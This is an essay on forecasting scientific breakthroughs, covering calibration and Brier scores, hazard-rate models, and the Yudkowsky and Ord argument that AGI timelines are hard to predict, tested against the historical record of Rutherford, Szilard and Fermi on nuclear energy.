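# Forecasting scientific breakthroughs and learning from failed predictions

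## What a breakthrough forecast says and how it can fail

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what people will be able to do, by when, and with what results. Much of it deals with gradual change, such as the falling price of solar panels, where a forecaster can extend a measured trend. A breakthrough, such as the aeroplane or the nuclear reactor, lets people do something nobody could do before, by a method nobody knows in advance. Breakthroughs are harder to forecast because, without knowing the method, a forecaster has no obvious way to measure how much work remains.

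Artificial intelligence has made the subject more urgent. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers disagree widely about when either will arrive, and several writers have studied earlier breakthroughs to judge how much to trust experts who say one is far off.

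### Possibility, timing and effect

A claim about a future technology may concern whether it is possible, when it will arrive, or what it will do. People often confuse the three. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had led American science during the war, told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket carrying an atomic bomb was "impossible for many years". *Profiles of the Future* (Clarke, 1962), a book on the limits of prediction by the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, treats the remark as a great blunder. The Soviet Union did build a rocket for this purpose, and used it to launch Sputnik in 1957. But it is hard to say what Bush got wrong, because his claim was ambiguous. He was mistaken if he meant that no such rocket could exist, but if he meant that nobody would build one for a long time, the verdict depends on whether twelve years is long.

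The American astronomer William H. Pickering, writing a few years after the first aeroplanes had flown, knew that flight was possible but underestimated how useful aircraft would become. He allowed that a machine might cross the Atlantic with one or two passengers, but he did not believe that aircraft would ever be fast or carry crowds across the ocean as steamships did. The power needed to overcome air resistance rises with the cube of speed, so he calculated that if 30 horsepower gave 40 miles per hour, 100 miles per hour would take 30 × (100/40)³, or about 470 horsepower. With the engines of the day, he saw no hope of racing a locomotive. His arithmetic was correct, but engines and airframes improved. Clarke notes that by Pickering's death in 1938 aeroplanes were flying at 400 miles per hour with far more than two people aboard.

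Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that timing is the hardest of these to predict. He thinks people can sometimes say useful things about what a development will do whenever it comes, but can rarely predict its date more than a year or two ahead. He may be right, but effects can be hard to predict too, since Pickering failed to foresee those of a machine that already existed.

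### Probabilities and how to score them

Bush's "many years" is also impossible to score. Words for likelihood have the same problem. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), a study of a large forecasting tournament, begins with the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but in their report to President Kennedy they wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report later claimed that they had expected readers to understand this as "not too good". The psychologist Philip Tetlock reports in Hidden Brain's *Guessing Games* that people translate "distinct possibility" into numbers ranging from about 20% to about 80%.

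A forecast that someone can check needs a date, a probability, and an event described well enough that people will later agree whether it happened. An example is a 10% chance that engineers will build a particular machine within twenty years. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. It is a property of a set of forecasts, so nobody can judge it from a single one.

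Weather forecasters were early to check their probabilities against outcomes. Glenn Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) examined 85 forecasts of rain. When forecasters gave rain a chance below 20%, it rained 7% of the time, which matched the forecasts. When they gave it 80% or more, it rained only half the time. They could tell wetter occasions from drier ones but were much too confident when they thought rain was very likely.

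Calibration is not enough by itself, though. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Brier proposed a score that takes in both qualities. In the form now usual for yes-or-no events, one writes *p* for the stated probability and *x* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and averages the squared differences over all *n* forecasts:

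Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *x*)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for "rain" and for "no rain", which doubles everything and gives a scale from 0 to 2.) Here are four forecasts, invented for illustration, each about whether something would happen within ten years:

| Invented forecast | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
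| A new malaria vaccine reaches patients | 90% | Happened | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Batteries double in capacity | 70% | Happened | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| Astronauts land on Mars | 20% | Did not happen | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| A fusion plant sells electricity | 10% | Happened | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |

The errors sum to 0.95, and dividing by four gives a Brier score of about 0.24. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so this forecaster looks barely better than someone who knew nothing. Most of the error comes from the fusion plant. If the plant had not arrived, the last error would have been 0.01 and the score about 0.04, which is excellent. Four forecasts are too few to judge a forecaster, because one event can change the score this much.

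Brier wanted a score that nobody could improve by hedging or by feigning certainty. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* and states *p*, her expected error is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². Only the last term depends on what she states, and it is zero when she states what she believes. But the penalty for misstating a belief can be very small. If she believes 10% and says "impossible", her expected error rises only from 0.09 to 0.10. This matters for breakthroughs because serious disagreements are often between people who would say "never" and people who would say "one in ten", and it takes a long record to tell them apart by Brier score.

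### What a single miss can show

If a perfectly calibrated expert gives a 10% chance to each of twenty unrelated inventions, two of them will arrive on average, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A later critic will therefore very likely find a "failed prediction" to quote. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when asked what he meant, said ten percent. Michael Aird (2020) points out in *Failures in technology forecasting?* that Fermi may have been well calibrated and this may just have been the one case in ten.

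The miss does carry some information. If the things this expert gives a 10% chance really happen 30% of the time, the breakthrough was three times as probable as it would be if the expert were calibrated. This factor of three is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. A ratio of 1 should change nobody's mind. A ratio of 3 would raise a 10% suspicion that the expert is miscalibrated in this way to 25%, which is a reason to look further but not much more. If the expert had instead said one in a thousand, and the rival theory were that such things happen a tenth of the time, the ratio would be 100 and the same 10% suspicion would rise to about 92%. It therefore matters whether the scientists in the famous stories flatly denied something or only doubted it, and, as with Fermi, we may not be able to tell which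 from the surviving phrase.

### Reference classes and hazard rates

The record of similar projects can supply a forecast's probability, but forecasters can overlook that record even when they know it. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied this kind of judgment, describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write an Israeli school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long a draft would take to finish, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox realised that about 40% had never finished, and he could recall none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He also rated the present team as slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate,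 which was as hopeful as everyone else's. The book took eight more years, and nobody ever used it.

The two-year estimate came from the inside view, or forecasting from details of the case at hand, such as the chapters already written and the plan for the rest. Fox's answer took the outside view, or forecasting from similar past cases. The other teams were the reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison, and the 40% was a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in that class. Kahneman recommends starting from the base rate and then adjusting for what is special about the case. In *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue that decision makers tend instead to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

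Kahneman also warns that the outside view's accuracy about the eight years in his own story was surely a fluke. He writes that it is no evidence for the method, which has to be justified on general grounds. Fox also had an easy reference class, since many teams write curricula, but it is much less clear which past cases resemble the invention of AGI.

For events that might come at any time, forecasters often use a hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet. A reader's comment under Yudkowsky's essay illustrates this with a twenty-sided die rolled until it shows a 1. Every roll has a 5% chance, whatever came before, so the expected wait is always twenty rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. If a breakthrough had the same 5% chance each year, a forecaster who understood the process perfectly would say "about twenty years, on average"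 every year, including the last one, and anyone who later looked up that last forecast would think she had been badly wrong. She would do better to add that the chance of a breakthrough within ten years is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Real research may not behave like a die. The chance of a breakthrough in a given year may rise as researchers find the missing pieces, and a long run of failures is a reason to think that chance was lower than people had supposed. But the example shows that experts can judge a breakthrough to be decades away, see it happen two years later, and still have made no mistake.

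### Errors in both directions

Forecasters can be too pessimistic, dismissing a breakthrough that is near as distant or impossible, or too optimistic, expecting one soon when it is far off. Pessimistic errors are easier to expose. When a scientist declares something impossible, its arrival proves him wrong, and people can go on quoting his mistake long afterward. An enthusiast whose promised breakthrough fails to come isn't proved wrong on any particular day unless he named a deadline, and even then he can move it.

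Clarke made an early attempt to classify such mistakes, mostly those of people who had been too pessimistic. He calls it a "failure of nerve" when someone has all the relevant facts, or could have them, and will not follow them to their conclusion. For example, in 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke puts the real figure at very roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was sound, but he had assumed a wasteful path and an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel working against gravity near the ground. Rocket pioneers had published the correct results years before. Clarke's other category, "failure of imagination", is when the vital facts are still undiscovered and the forecaster does not allow that they might exist. His example is the philosopher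 Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that astronomers could never learn what the heavenly bodies are made of. Astronomers later learned this with the spectroscope, which reveals a star's chemical make-up from its light.

The distinction between failures of nerve and failures of imagination is useful, even though the names sound like moral judgments, because closer study of the case may help prevent only the first kind. Campbell's 1941 error was a failure of nerve, and a careful reader could have caught it by going to the library. Comte's 1835 error was a failure of imagination that nobody could have caught. Clarke does not blame him for it, because he thinks breakthroughs of this kind can never be anticipated. The best one could do in such cases is ask how often confident claims of impossibility have proved wrong, counting the claims that held up as well.

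Clarke did no such counting. He asserts that failures of nerve seem more common and that too much imagination is much rarer than too little, but his evidence is a collection of striking cases. He is also gentle with people who were too optimistic. Charles Babbage had worked out the principles of automatic computing by 1819 and spent most of his life and much of his fortune trying to build such a machine, but nobody at the time could cut the gears precisely enough. Fast automatic computers came with electronics in the 1940s. Clarke describes Babbage as born a hundred years too soon, but Babbage was also wrong about the date by about a century, even though he was right that the machine was possible. Clarke also claims that anything theoretically possible will be achieved if people want it enough, and no delay can count against this rule because it gives no date.

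### The dispute

Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher Toby Ord all cite cases in which a leading scientist dismissed something that arrived soon afterwards. They use these cases to argue that people should begin preparing for advanced AI before anyone can say when it will come. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord grants that eminent scientists' doubts are a reason for scepticism about a technology, but not for betting our lives against it, since "their track record just isn't good enough for that".

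Aird largely agrees with that conclusion but disputes the evidence for it. He observes that writers keep citing the same few cases, that the details are murkier than the retellings suggest, and that writers who went looking for failures were bound to find some. Others complain that forecasters also predict breakthroughs too early. In October 2017, a commenter on the discussion site MetaFilter replied to Yudkowsky's essay that people had been saying artificial intelligence was ten years away since long before the commenter was born. Yudkowsky himself concedes that people also said powered flight was decades away when it really was.

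## State the argument that breakthroughs look distant until they arrive

Yudkowsky can make that concession because he claims only that people who say "fifty years" would say much the same thing whether the breakthrough was fifty years away or two, not that they are usually wrong. A listener therefore learns very little about the date from their estimate.

### Why experts say "fifty years"

When someone asks a researcher how far off a machine is, often all she can honestly say is "I don't see how to do it". Yudkowsky first argues that she would feel the same whether the missing idea was fifty years away or a rival would find it next spring. To give a reasoned date, she would need to know which ideas are missing and how hard each will be to find, and he thinks people rarely know that until they have almost all of them.

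The people doing the work do eventually stop feeling that a breakthrough is distant. Yudkowsky writes that by three months before Fermi's reactor first ran in 1942, Fermi no longer thought nuclear energy was impossible or decades away, because he could see how to get it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later gave a slightly different account in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. There they write that Fermi stayed sceptical almost until the reactor was built. In both accounts, Fermi had little warning even though he was in charge.

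Hindsight makes this hard to appreciate, because a reader of aviation history already knows which experiments mattered. Yudkowsky supposes that people at the time heard enthusiasts promise great changes and sober scientists dispute them, and had probably heard much the same decades earlier. He suspects that the best forecasters said "could be tomorrow, could be decades" on both occasions, which would have been a good forecast but no help in picking a date.

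Yudkowsky's second point is that a breakthrough arrives when the best-informed people in the field are ready, while most people who offer opinions know only about as much as the average researcher. When Fermi's team was building its reactor at the University of Chicago, a physicist elsewhere could have truthfully said that he knew of no way to build one, but this would have been only weak evidence about whether Fermi's team could. Yudkowsky complains that people don't correct for this difference in knowledge and instead rely on their own sense of how hard the problem is.

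The right size of the correction depends on how much the leaders hide. In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Aird objects that the wartime nuclear projects were far more secretive than AI research, which seemed to him "worryingly open" in 2020. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the comments that OpenAI had recently begun to become less open. He added that what matters is how open the laboratories will be when the largest advances come, which nobody could observe in 2020.

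Third, in the popular articles Yudkowsky had read by 2017, heads of AI laboratories often argued that AGI must be far off because even current results took such painful work. He replies that better tools make the same work easier over time. He asked on Twitter how many years it takes before one computer science graduate can do in a week anything the whole field could once do with neural networks, the brain-inspired programs behind modern AI. The most common answer was five. But a leading researcher never feels her job getting easier, because nobody pays her to do what a student can do in a week. She moves on to the next hard problem, so her work feels as difficult as ever, however fast the field is moving.

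This argument explains well why a researcher's daily frustration is a poor guide to dates, but it is weaker evidence about AGI. Yudkowsky admits that he did not know the credentials of the people who answered him. Their five-year figure describes how quickly people learn to repeat something that someone has already done, and nobody had built AGI. Better tools presumably speed up the search for a missing idea too, but the figure doesn't show by how much.

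He also suspects that experts who say "decades" are estimating how long the job would take with today's tools and knowledge. He is guessing at their reasoning, and his evidence is that he has never read an article in which one of them describes trying to correct for this mistake.

### Ord's more cautious version

Ord makes a more modest argument, objecting only to betting our lives on experts' denials that a breakthrough is near. In an endnote to *The Precipice*, he grants that there is "no shortage" of technologies that scientists announced as imminent but that arrived decades late, in a very different form, or never. He claims only that technology "can easily" beat the forecasts, not that it usually does.

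His argument requires early arrivals to be common enough to matter, so a long list of late ones would not refute him. How common is enough depends on how bad the consequences of an early arrival would be. The philosopher Huw Price gives the general rule in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real one is so dangerous, and criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free because convicting the innocent is worse.

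Price's main historical example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100 launches. Even on the engineers' figure, any given launch would very probably succeed, so a manager could have been right to expect success and still wrong to disregard the danger.

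Suppose leading scientists are right 95% of the time when they say a technology won't arrive within twenty years. An investor would be happy with that accuracy. But if the technology might kill everyone, a 5% chance that it arrives sooner is far too high to ignore.

Under Price's rule, someone must still estimate the chance of early arrival, and no forecaster could show that she had met the rule's standard. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI, Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he puts at about one in ten million flights. Showing from experience that a kind of forecast fails so rarely would take tens of millions of forecasts. So under the rule, people should nearly always take a claim of extinction seriously if it has some support, but the rule doesn't determine how much they should spend on it.

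### The arithmetic of always looking far off

The twenty-sided die is a simple model of Yudkowsky's claim, and a little algebra shows why the average wait never shrinks. Let *h* be a hazard rate that never changes, and let *W* be the average wait. The forecaster must always wait at least one year, and with probability 1 − *h* she then finds herself exactly where she started, with the same average wait ahead of her:

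*W* = 1 + (1 − *h*)*W*, which gives *W* = 1/*h*

With a 5% hazard, *W* is twenty years, and nothing in the equation depends on how long she has waited already. The chance of a breakthrough within the next *n* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

For five years that is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and it too stays the same for as long as she waits.

A forecast of "twenty years away, on average" includes a 23% chance that the breakthrough will arrive within five years, but a listener will probably conclude that nothing will happen in that time. More than half of all waits end within fourteen years, and a few very long ones raise the average to twenty.

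In this model, a historian who studies past breakthroughs will always find a competent forecast of "twenty years" made shortly before, but a breakthrough follows such a forecast within two years only about 10% of the time (1 − 0.95²). People now forming a view about AGI know the forecast but not the outcome, so the 10% is the relevant figure for them, if the model fits at all.

In the model, nobody can see any progress towards the goal. Each roll either succeeds or leaves everything as it was. In many projects, though, people can see progress. Tunnel builders know how much rock is left, so they would be foolish to estimate the same remaining time every year.

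A hypothetical project has four stages, which researchers must complete in order. Each year they have a 20% chance of finishing the current stage. Each stage therefore takes five years on average, and the whole project averages twenty, like the die.

| Invented case | Average wait | Chance of success within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Die, at any time | 20 years | 23% |
| Project with four stages left | 20 years | 0.7% |
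| Project with three stages left | 15 years | 6% |
| Project with two stages left | 10 years | 26% |
| Project with one stage left | 5 years | 67% |

An expert on this project could say "not in the next five years" at the start and almost certainly be right, although the average wait is the same as for the die. Her forecast would also improve as the work went on, and with one stage left she would no longer call the goal distant.

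AI research has some features of each model. Laboratories measure progress constantly, so the research isn't simply like rolling a die. But in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord points out that AI systems keep going from poor scores to nearly perfect ones on test after test, without anyone learning whether they still need one more layer of abilities or ten. The research organisation METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and Ord says that even if its trend continues exactly, nobody knows what length of task would amount to AGI.

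Forecasters can watch the stages being finished but can't tell which row of the table they are in. If a forecaster thought that one, two, three or four remaining stages were equally likely, she would average the four chances and get 25%, almost the same as the die gives. So Yudkowsky's conclusion can hold even when progress is visible, provided that nobody knows how many stages remain. But if researchers finished a stage and it wasn't the last, she could rule out having started in the bottom row, and her estimate would rise to 33%.

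### Knowing that without knowing when

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in 2025, in the companion page *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*. In 1939 Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, wrote to warn the American government about atomic weapons, but he could not have said that the first one would be ready to test in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the arrival of dangerous AI an easy call and its date a hard one, which they don't attempt. They also note that not knowing when AI will come is different from knowing that it is a long way off.

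Someone can be nearly sure that a breakthrough will happen and have almost no idea when. If a breakthrough that hasn't yet happened has a 5% chance of happening each year, it is more than 99% likely to happen within a century, even though it is unlikely to happen in any particular year.

The first call may not have been easy, though. Someone who rolls a die knows that one of its faces has a 1 on it. Szilard knew something comparable by 1939, since physicists had just discovered that uranium atoms could split. But Fermi knew about the same discovery and gave a chain reaction only a 10% chance. The call seems easy now because it proved correct. Szilard's story also doesn't show how many other people were as sure as he was about technologies that never came.

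Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Metaculus, a website where a large community makes forecasts. In 2021 the community expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049, a year later in 2037, and by 2023 in 2033. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a sign of how unpredictable AI is. But if waiting for AI were like waiting on the die, the forecasters should have pushed their expected date back by one year every year. Instead they brought it forward by twelve years in the first year, presumably because progress had surprised them.

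If forecasters keep moving their dates earlier, that is some reason to think their current date is still too late, and it is better evidence for an early arrival than how distant a breakthrough feels. But those figures stop in 2023, and individual forecasters have since moved in both directions. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Ord reports that Kokotajlo's estimates for the automation of remote work have become later, while the more cautious researcher Ege Erdil's have become earlier.

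### From "nobody knows" to a date

One commenter on *Failures in technology forecasting?* argued that critics of Ord and Yudkowsky were looking at the wrong number, because how uncertain an expert should be about a new technology matters much more than whether her single best estimate is high or low.

If researchers are as likely to say "I don't see how to do it" two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the remark shouldn't change anyone's forecast. A listener who had given AGI a 10% chance of arriving within five years should still give it 10%. Yudkowsky has removed a reason for thinking that AGI is distant without giving one for thinking that it is near. In practice, the remark is probably weak evidence that there is some way to go when it comes from an insider, since people like Fermi did eventually see how to do it.

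His point about tools does favour earlier dates, because experts who forget that their tools will improve will tend to name dates that are too late. But forecasters also name dates that are too early because they forget about obstacles, as Kahneman's textbook team did when they expected to finish in about two years. An expert who says "fifty years" may well be making both mistakes, and we can't tell which is larger just by thinking about it. Even correcting only for the forgotten improvement in tools might turn fifty years into thirty, which is still not soon.

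Agar and Whatley, a philosopher and an editor who write sceptically about technology, warn against the opposite error, "horizon bias". *How to Think about Progress*, their book with Dan Weijers, describes this as thinking that ambitious targets are closer than they are. They agree that a lone genius could solve cancer or climate change tomorrow, but say that someone who buys a lottery ticket and then bids on a mansion has decided badly, even if the ticket wins. This is a good answer to anyone who moves from "it could come tomorrow" to "expect it soon". It doesn't answer Ord, who is asking people not to ignore a possible disaster and thinks the odds are much higher than a lottery's.

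Ord's own estimate, in *Broad Timelines*, covers a wide range. He gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within three years, about a 20% chance within five years, an even chance by 2038, and a 10% chance of taking more than a century. (By transformative AI he means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.) If the yearly chance stayed constant, as with repeated rolls of a die, a 20% chance over five years would grow to 90% after about 52 years, so Ord gives a very long wait a much higher probability than the die does.

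None of these figures follows from the observation that breakthroughs look distant until they arrive. Ord argues for a broad range mainly because well-informed people disagree so much and many of them are very unsure themselves, and the midpoint is his own judgment. He also warns politicians against picking whichever part of the range suits them. If experts give a volcano a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor of the town beside it can't plan only for a quiet year just because the experts consider one credible, and she can't announce that it is about to erupt either.

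## Check the famous failed predictions against the historical record

Ord and Yudkowsky tell the same three stories about failed predictions: Ernest Rutherford on atomic energy, Enrico Fermi on the chain reaction, and Wilbur Wright on flight. In each, a leading expert dismisses something that he or someone else achieves within a few years. The surviving records support some parts of these stories much better than others, and the details change what each story is evidence for.

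### What Rutherford said

On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, gave a talk on splitting atoms to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. He called hopes of getting power this way "moonshine", but reporters disagreed about the rest of the sentence. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, reproduces the next day's report in *The Times*, in which Rutherford dismissed anyone who "looked for a source of power in the transformation of the atoms". *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), *Nature*'s account of the meeting, signed A. F., gives the phrase as "the merest moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (1986), by the historians Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, gives a milder version, in which Rutherford denied only that anyone could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".

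The Ashburton Guardian's *SPLITTING THE ATOM* (1933), in New Zealand, reported that scientists had split the atom into "at least eighty constituents", presumably a muddled reference to the eighty or so known elements. Rutherford's biographer John Campbell, in *Quotes By and About Rutherford*, warns that the physicist's sayings "alter with time and country" and that people often use them out of context. The wording matters a good deal here because the mildest version is a true statement about the physics of 1933, while the harshest dismisses the whole idea.

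Rutherford was discussing a method used at his laboratory in Cambridge, where John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton had built a machine that fired protons at lithium. When a proton hit a nucleus, the nucleus split and released about 17 million electron volts, far more than the proton carried. But Rutherford later estimated that only one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the machine would use about six million times as much energy as it released, so he was right that nobody could run a power station this way.

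Rutherford was also responding to thirty years of enthusiasm about atomic energy. In 1900 an American chemist had wondered whether radium would soon light bicycle lamps, and in January 1933 remarks by the president of MIT led to the headline "Science Now Ready to Harness Vast Force". After Rutherford's talk, the Associated Press asked other American scientists for their views. Three, including the Columbia physicist I. I. Rabi, agreed with him about the technical limits. Another physicist did not believe that the discovery of new principles had ended, and Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". Readers of that story could see that experts disagreed, but modern retellings leave this out.

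Niels Bohr's forecast about practical nuclear energy is a better example of a failed prediction than Rutherford's. In January 1936 he told the Royal Danish Academy that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". Bohr was perhaps the leading theorist of the nucleus, he was giving a formal address, and his claim wasn't limited to one machine. Less than three years later, chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the reaction that made nuclear power possible.

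### Szilard and "the very next morning"

In *The Precipice*, Ord writes that Leo Szilard discovered the idea of the chain reaction "the very next morning" after Rutherford's talk. In a note, he adds that people dispute the exact timing and how much of the puzzle Szilard had solved.

Badash and colleagues describe a slower process. Rutherford's remark bothered Szilard, who had read an H. G. Wells novel about atomic bombs. He went to Cambridge and proposed a two-step chain reaction, in which alpha particles would knock protons out of light elements and those protons would split lithium into more alpha particles. Both steps succeeded so rarely that the chain would have died out at once. Rutherford was annoyed enough to complain to the first person he met in the corridor, and Szilard told his friend Edward Teller that Rutherford had thrown him out of the office.

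In this account, Szilard turned to neutrons only afterwards. A neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel it. While walking in London, he realised that if some element absorbed one neutron and gave off two, the reaction could sustain itself. A reader's comment under the Backreaction post, citing Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, places the moment at a traffic light in late 1933. The earliest dated record that Badash and colleagues mention is a patent application from the spring of 1934. So the idea came within about eight months of the talk, but the evidence that it came the next morning is much weaker.

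Szilard also had the wrong element. He first expected beryllium to work, and later indium, but neither does. In the last days of 1938 he gave up and wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent, which he had assigned to it to keep the patent secret. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium. Szilard heard the news in January and cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter. This seems to be better evidence for Yudkowsky's argument than Rutherford's remark is, because Szilard had thought harder about the chain reaction than anyone and still abandoned his patent just as Hahn and Strassmann found the reaction it needed.

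Michael Aird, in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, thinks it matters that Rutherford provoked Szilard. If the prediction helped cause the discovery that refuted it, its failure is less surprising than if the discovery had been about to happen anyway. A commenter replied that this supports Ord and Yudkowsky, because Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to inspire a great discovery. The commenter added that if confident dismissals regularly backfired, the situation would be even worse, because the gravest dangers would come from areas where experts saw none. Aird partly conceded the point, though he expects such effects to be small compared with ordinary errors.

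The commenter's logic is stronger, but both sides probably overrate the importance of Rutherford's provocation. Szilard's secret patents did not lead Hahn and Strassmann to fission, and other physicists thought of chain reactions without him. In 1934 the Soviet theorist Lev Landau said that a reaction in which neutrons released more neutrons would be enough. John Dunning of Columbia wrote in his notebook in 1939 that he had been considering a chain reaction since 1932–35. If Rutherford had kept quiet, nuclear energy would very likely have arrived at about the same time.

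### Whether Rutherford meant it

Ord also mentions a suggestion that Rutherford was deliberately hiding the possibility of a weapon. He credits it to the historian John G. Jenkin, whose name he misspells as "Jenkins (2011)". In a passage that Backreaction quotes, Jenkin argues that Rutherford followed "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone, for as long as possible" the prospect of a devastating new weapon.

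Rutherford had thought about the danger. In 1916 he said publicly that he hoped nobody would learn to release the atom's energy until people had learned to live in peace, and Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as fearing that it would be released too early. Around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. Badash and colleagues find it hard to tell whether this was a real hunch or idle talk.

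But his doubts predated the discovery of the neutron. In *THE POWER OF THE ATOM*, a newspaper item from the 1920s, he doubted that anyone could control the atom well enough to do the world's work. In private he told an old friend not to worry, because if atoms could set one another off "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". In a public lecture in January 1936, he said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" for releasing energy if someone could produce them cheaply in quantity. He would have been unlikely to announce this if he were trying to hide that route. On this evidence he probably meant what he said in 1933, although he was less sure of it than the word "moonshine" suggests.

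Ord argues that his point holds even if Jenkin is right, because the public could not trust the leading authority's confident statement either way. Aird sensibly accepts this only for cases where an expert might have a reason to play down a danger. A listener who suspects concealment should look into the expert's motives, and the expert's past accuracy will not help much.

### When an outsider could have known

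The twelve years from Rutherford's talk to the bomb were not equally mysterious throughout.

| Date | Event | Did the public know? |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1932 | James Chadwick discovers the neutron; Cockcroft and Walton split lithium | Yes |
| September 1933 | Rutherford's "moonshine" talk | Yes |
| Spring 1934 | Szilard files his first patent application | No |
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann find that uranium has split | Yes, from January 1939 |
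| March–April 1939 | Teams in Paris and New York find that splitting uranium releases more neutrons | Yes |
| Spring 1941 | Chadwick concludes that a bomb is inevitable | No |
| December 1942 | Fermi's reactor runs in Chicago | No |
| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Yes |

Before 1939, an attentive outsider had little reason to expect nuclear energy soon. The best forecast of the period may have come from the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky, who thought in 1922 that people would inevitably harness atomic energy, perhaps in the near future and perhaps after a century. This is almost exactly the "could be tomorrow, could be decades" that Yudkowsky attributes to the best forecasters. In 1924, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected people to reach the Moon before they harnessed atomic energy.

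From January 1939 the evidence changed quickly. On 28 January the Washington *Evening Star* put the splitting of uranium on its front page, although its reporter wrote that the finding had no significance "at present" as a practical source of power. A *New York Times* editorial suggested that Rutherford and other sceptics might have been wrong after all, and the paper's science editor soon discussed how to shield power station workers from radiation. By the end of April, physicists had found the extra neutrons that a chain reaction needs. Someone who followed the news could have become much more confident in nuclear energy more than three years before the first reactor and six years before the bomb.

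Physicists also changed their minds, but much more about whether a bomb was possible than about when it might be built. Badash and colleagues found that it was common knowledge in 1939 that a bomb had come closer, yet most nuclear physicists thought that if anyone built one, it would be the next generation.

### Fermi's ten percent

Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell all use Fermi's doubts of 1939 about the chain reaction. Ord quotes his words, "remote possibility", while Yudkowsky reports the 10% behind them as 90% confidence that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Some physics is needed to judge how bad a forecast this was. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases a number of new neutrons, which averages *ν*. Some escape from the uranium, impurities absorb others, and a fraction *f* go on to split another nucleus. Each splitting therefore causes, on average,

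*k* = *ν* × *f*

further splittings. The reaction keeps going only if *k* is at least 1. The true value of *ν* is about 2.5, so at least 40% of the neutrons must find another nucleus to split. To take two invented cases, if 36% did so, *k* would be 0.9 and the reaction would die out. If 44% did so, *k* would be 1.1, and one splitting would lead to about 14,000 in the hundredth generation.

When news of fission reached America in January 1939, nobody had measured *ν*, and *f* depended on how pure a material engineers could make and how they arranged it. Measurements in March and April put *ν* between 2 and 3.5, which made a chain reaction look much more plausible. Ord and Yudkowsky give only the year of Fermi's remark, but 10% would have been easier to defend in January than in May. Otto Frisch, who had helped explain fission, at first thought a chain reaction could not work because uranium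 deposits still existed in the ground. Rutherford had reassured his friend with much the same argument. Fermi's team then spent more than three years building dozens of experimental piles of uranium and graphite before one sustained a chain reaction on 2 December 1942.

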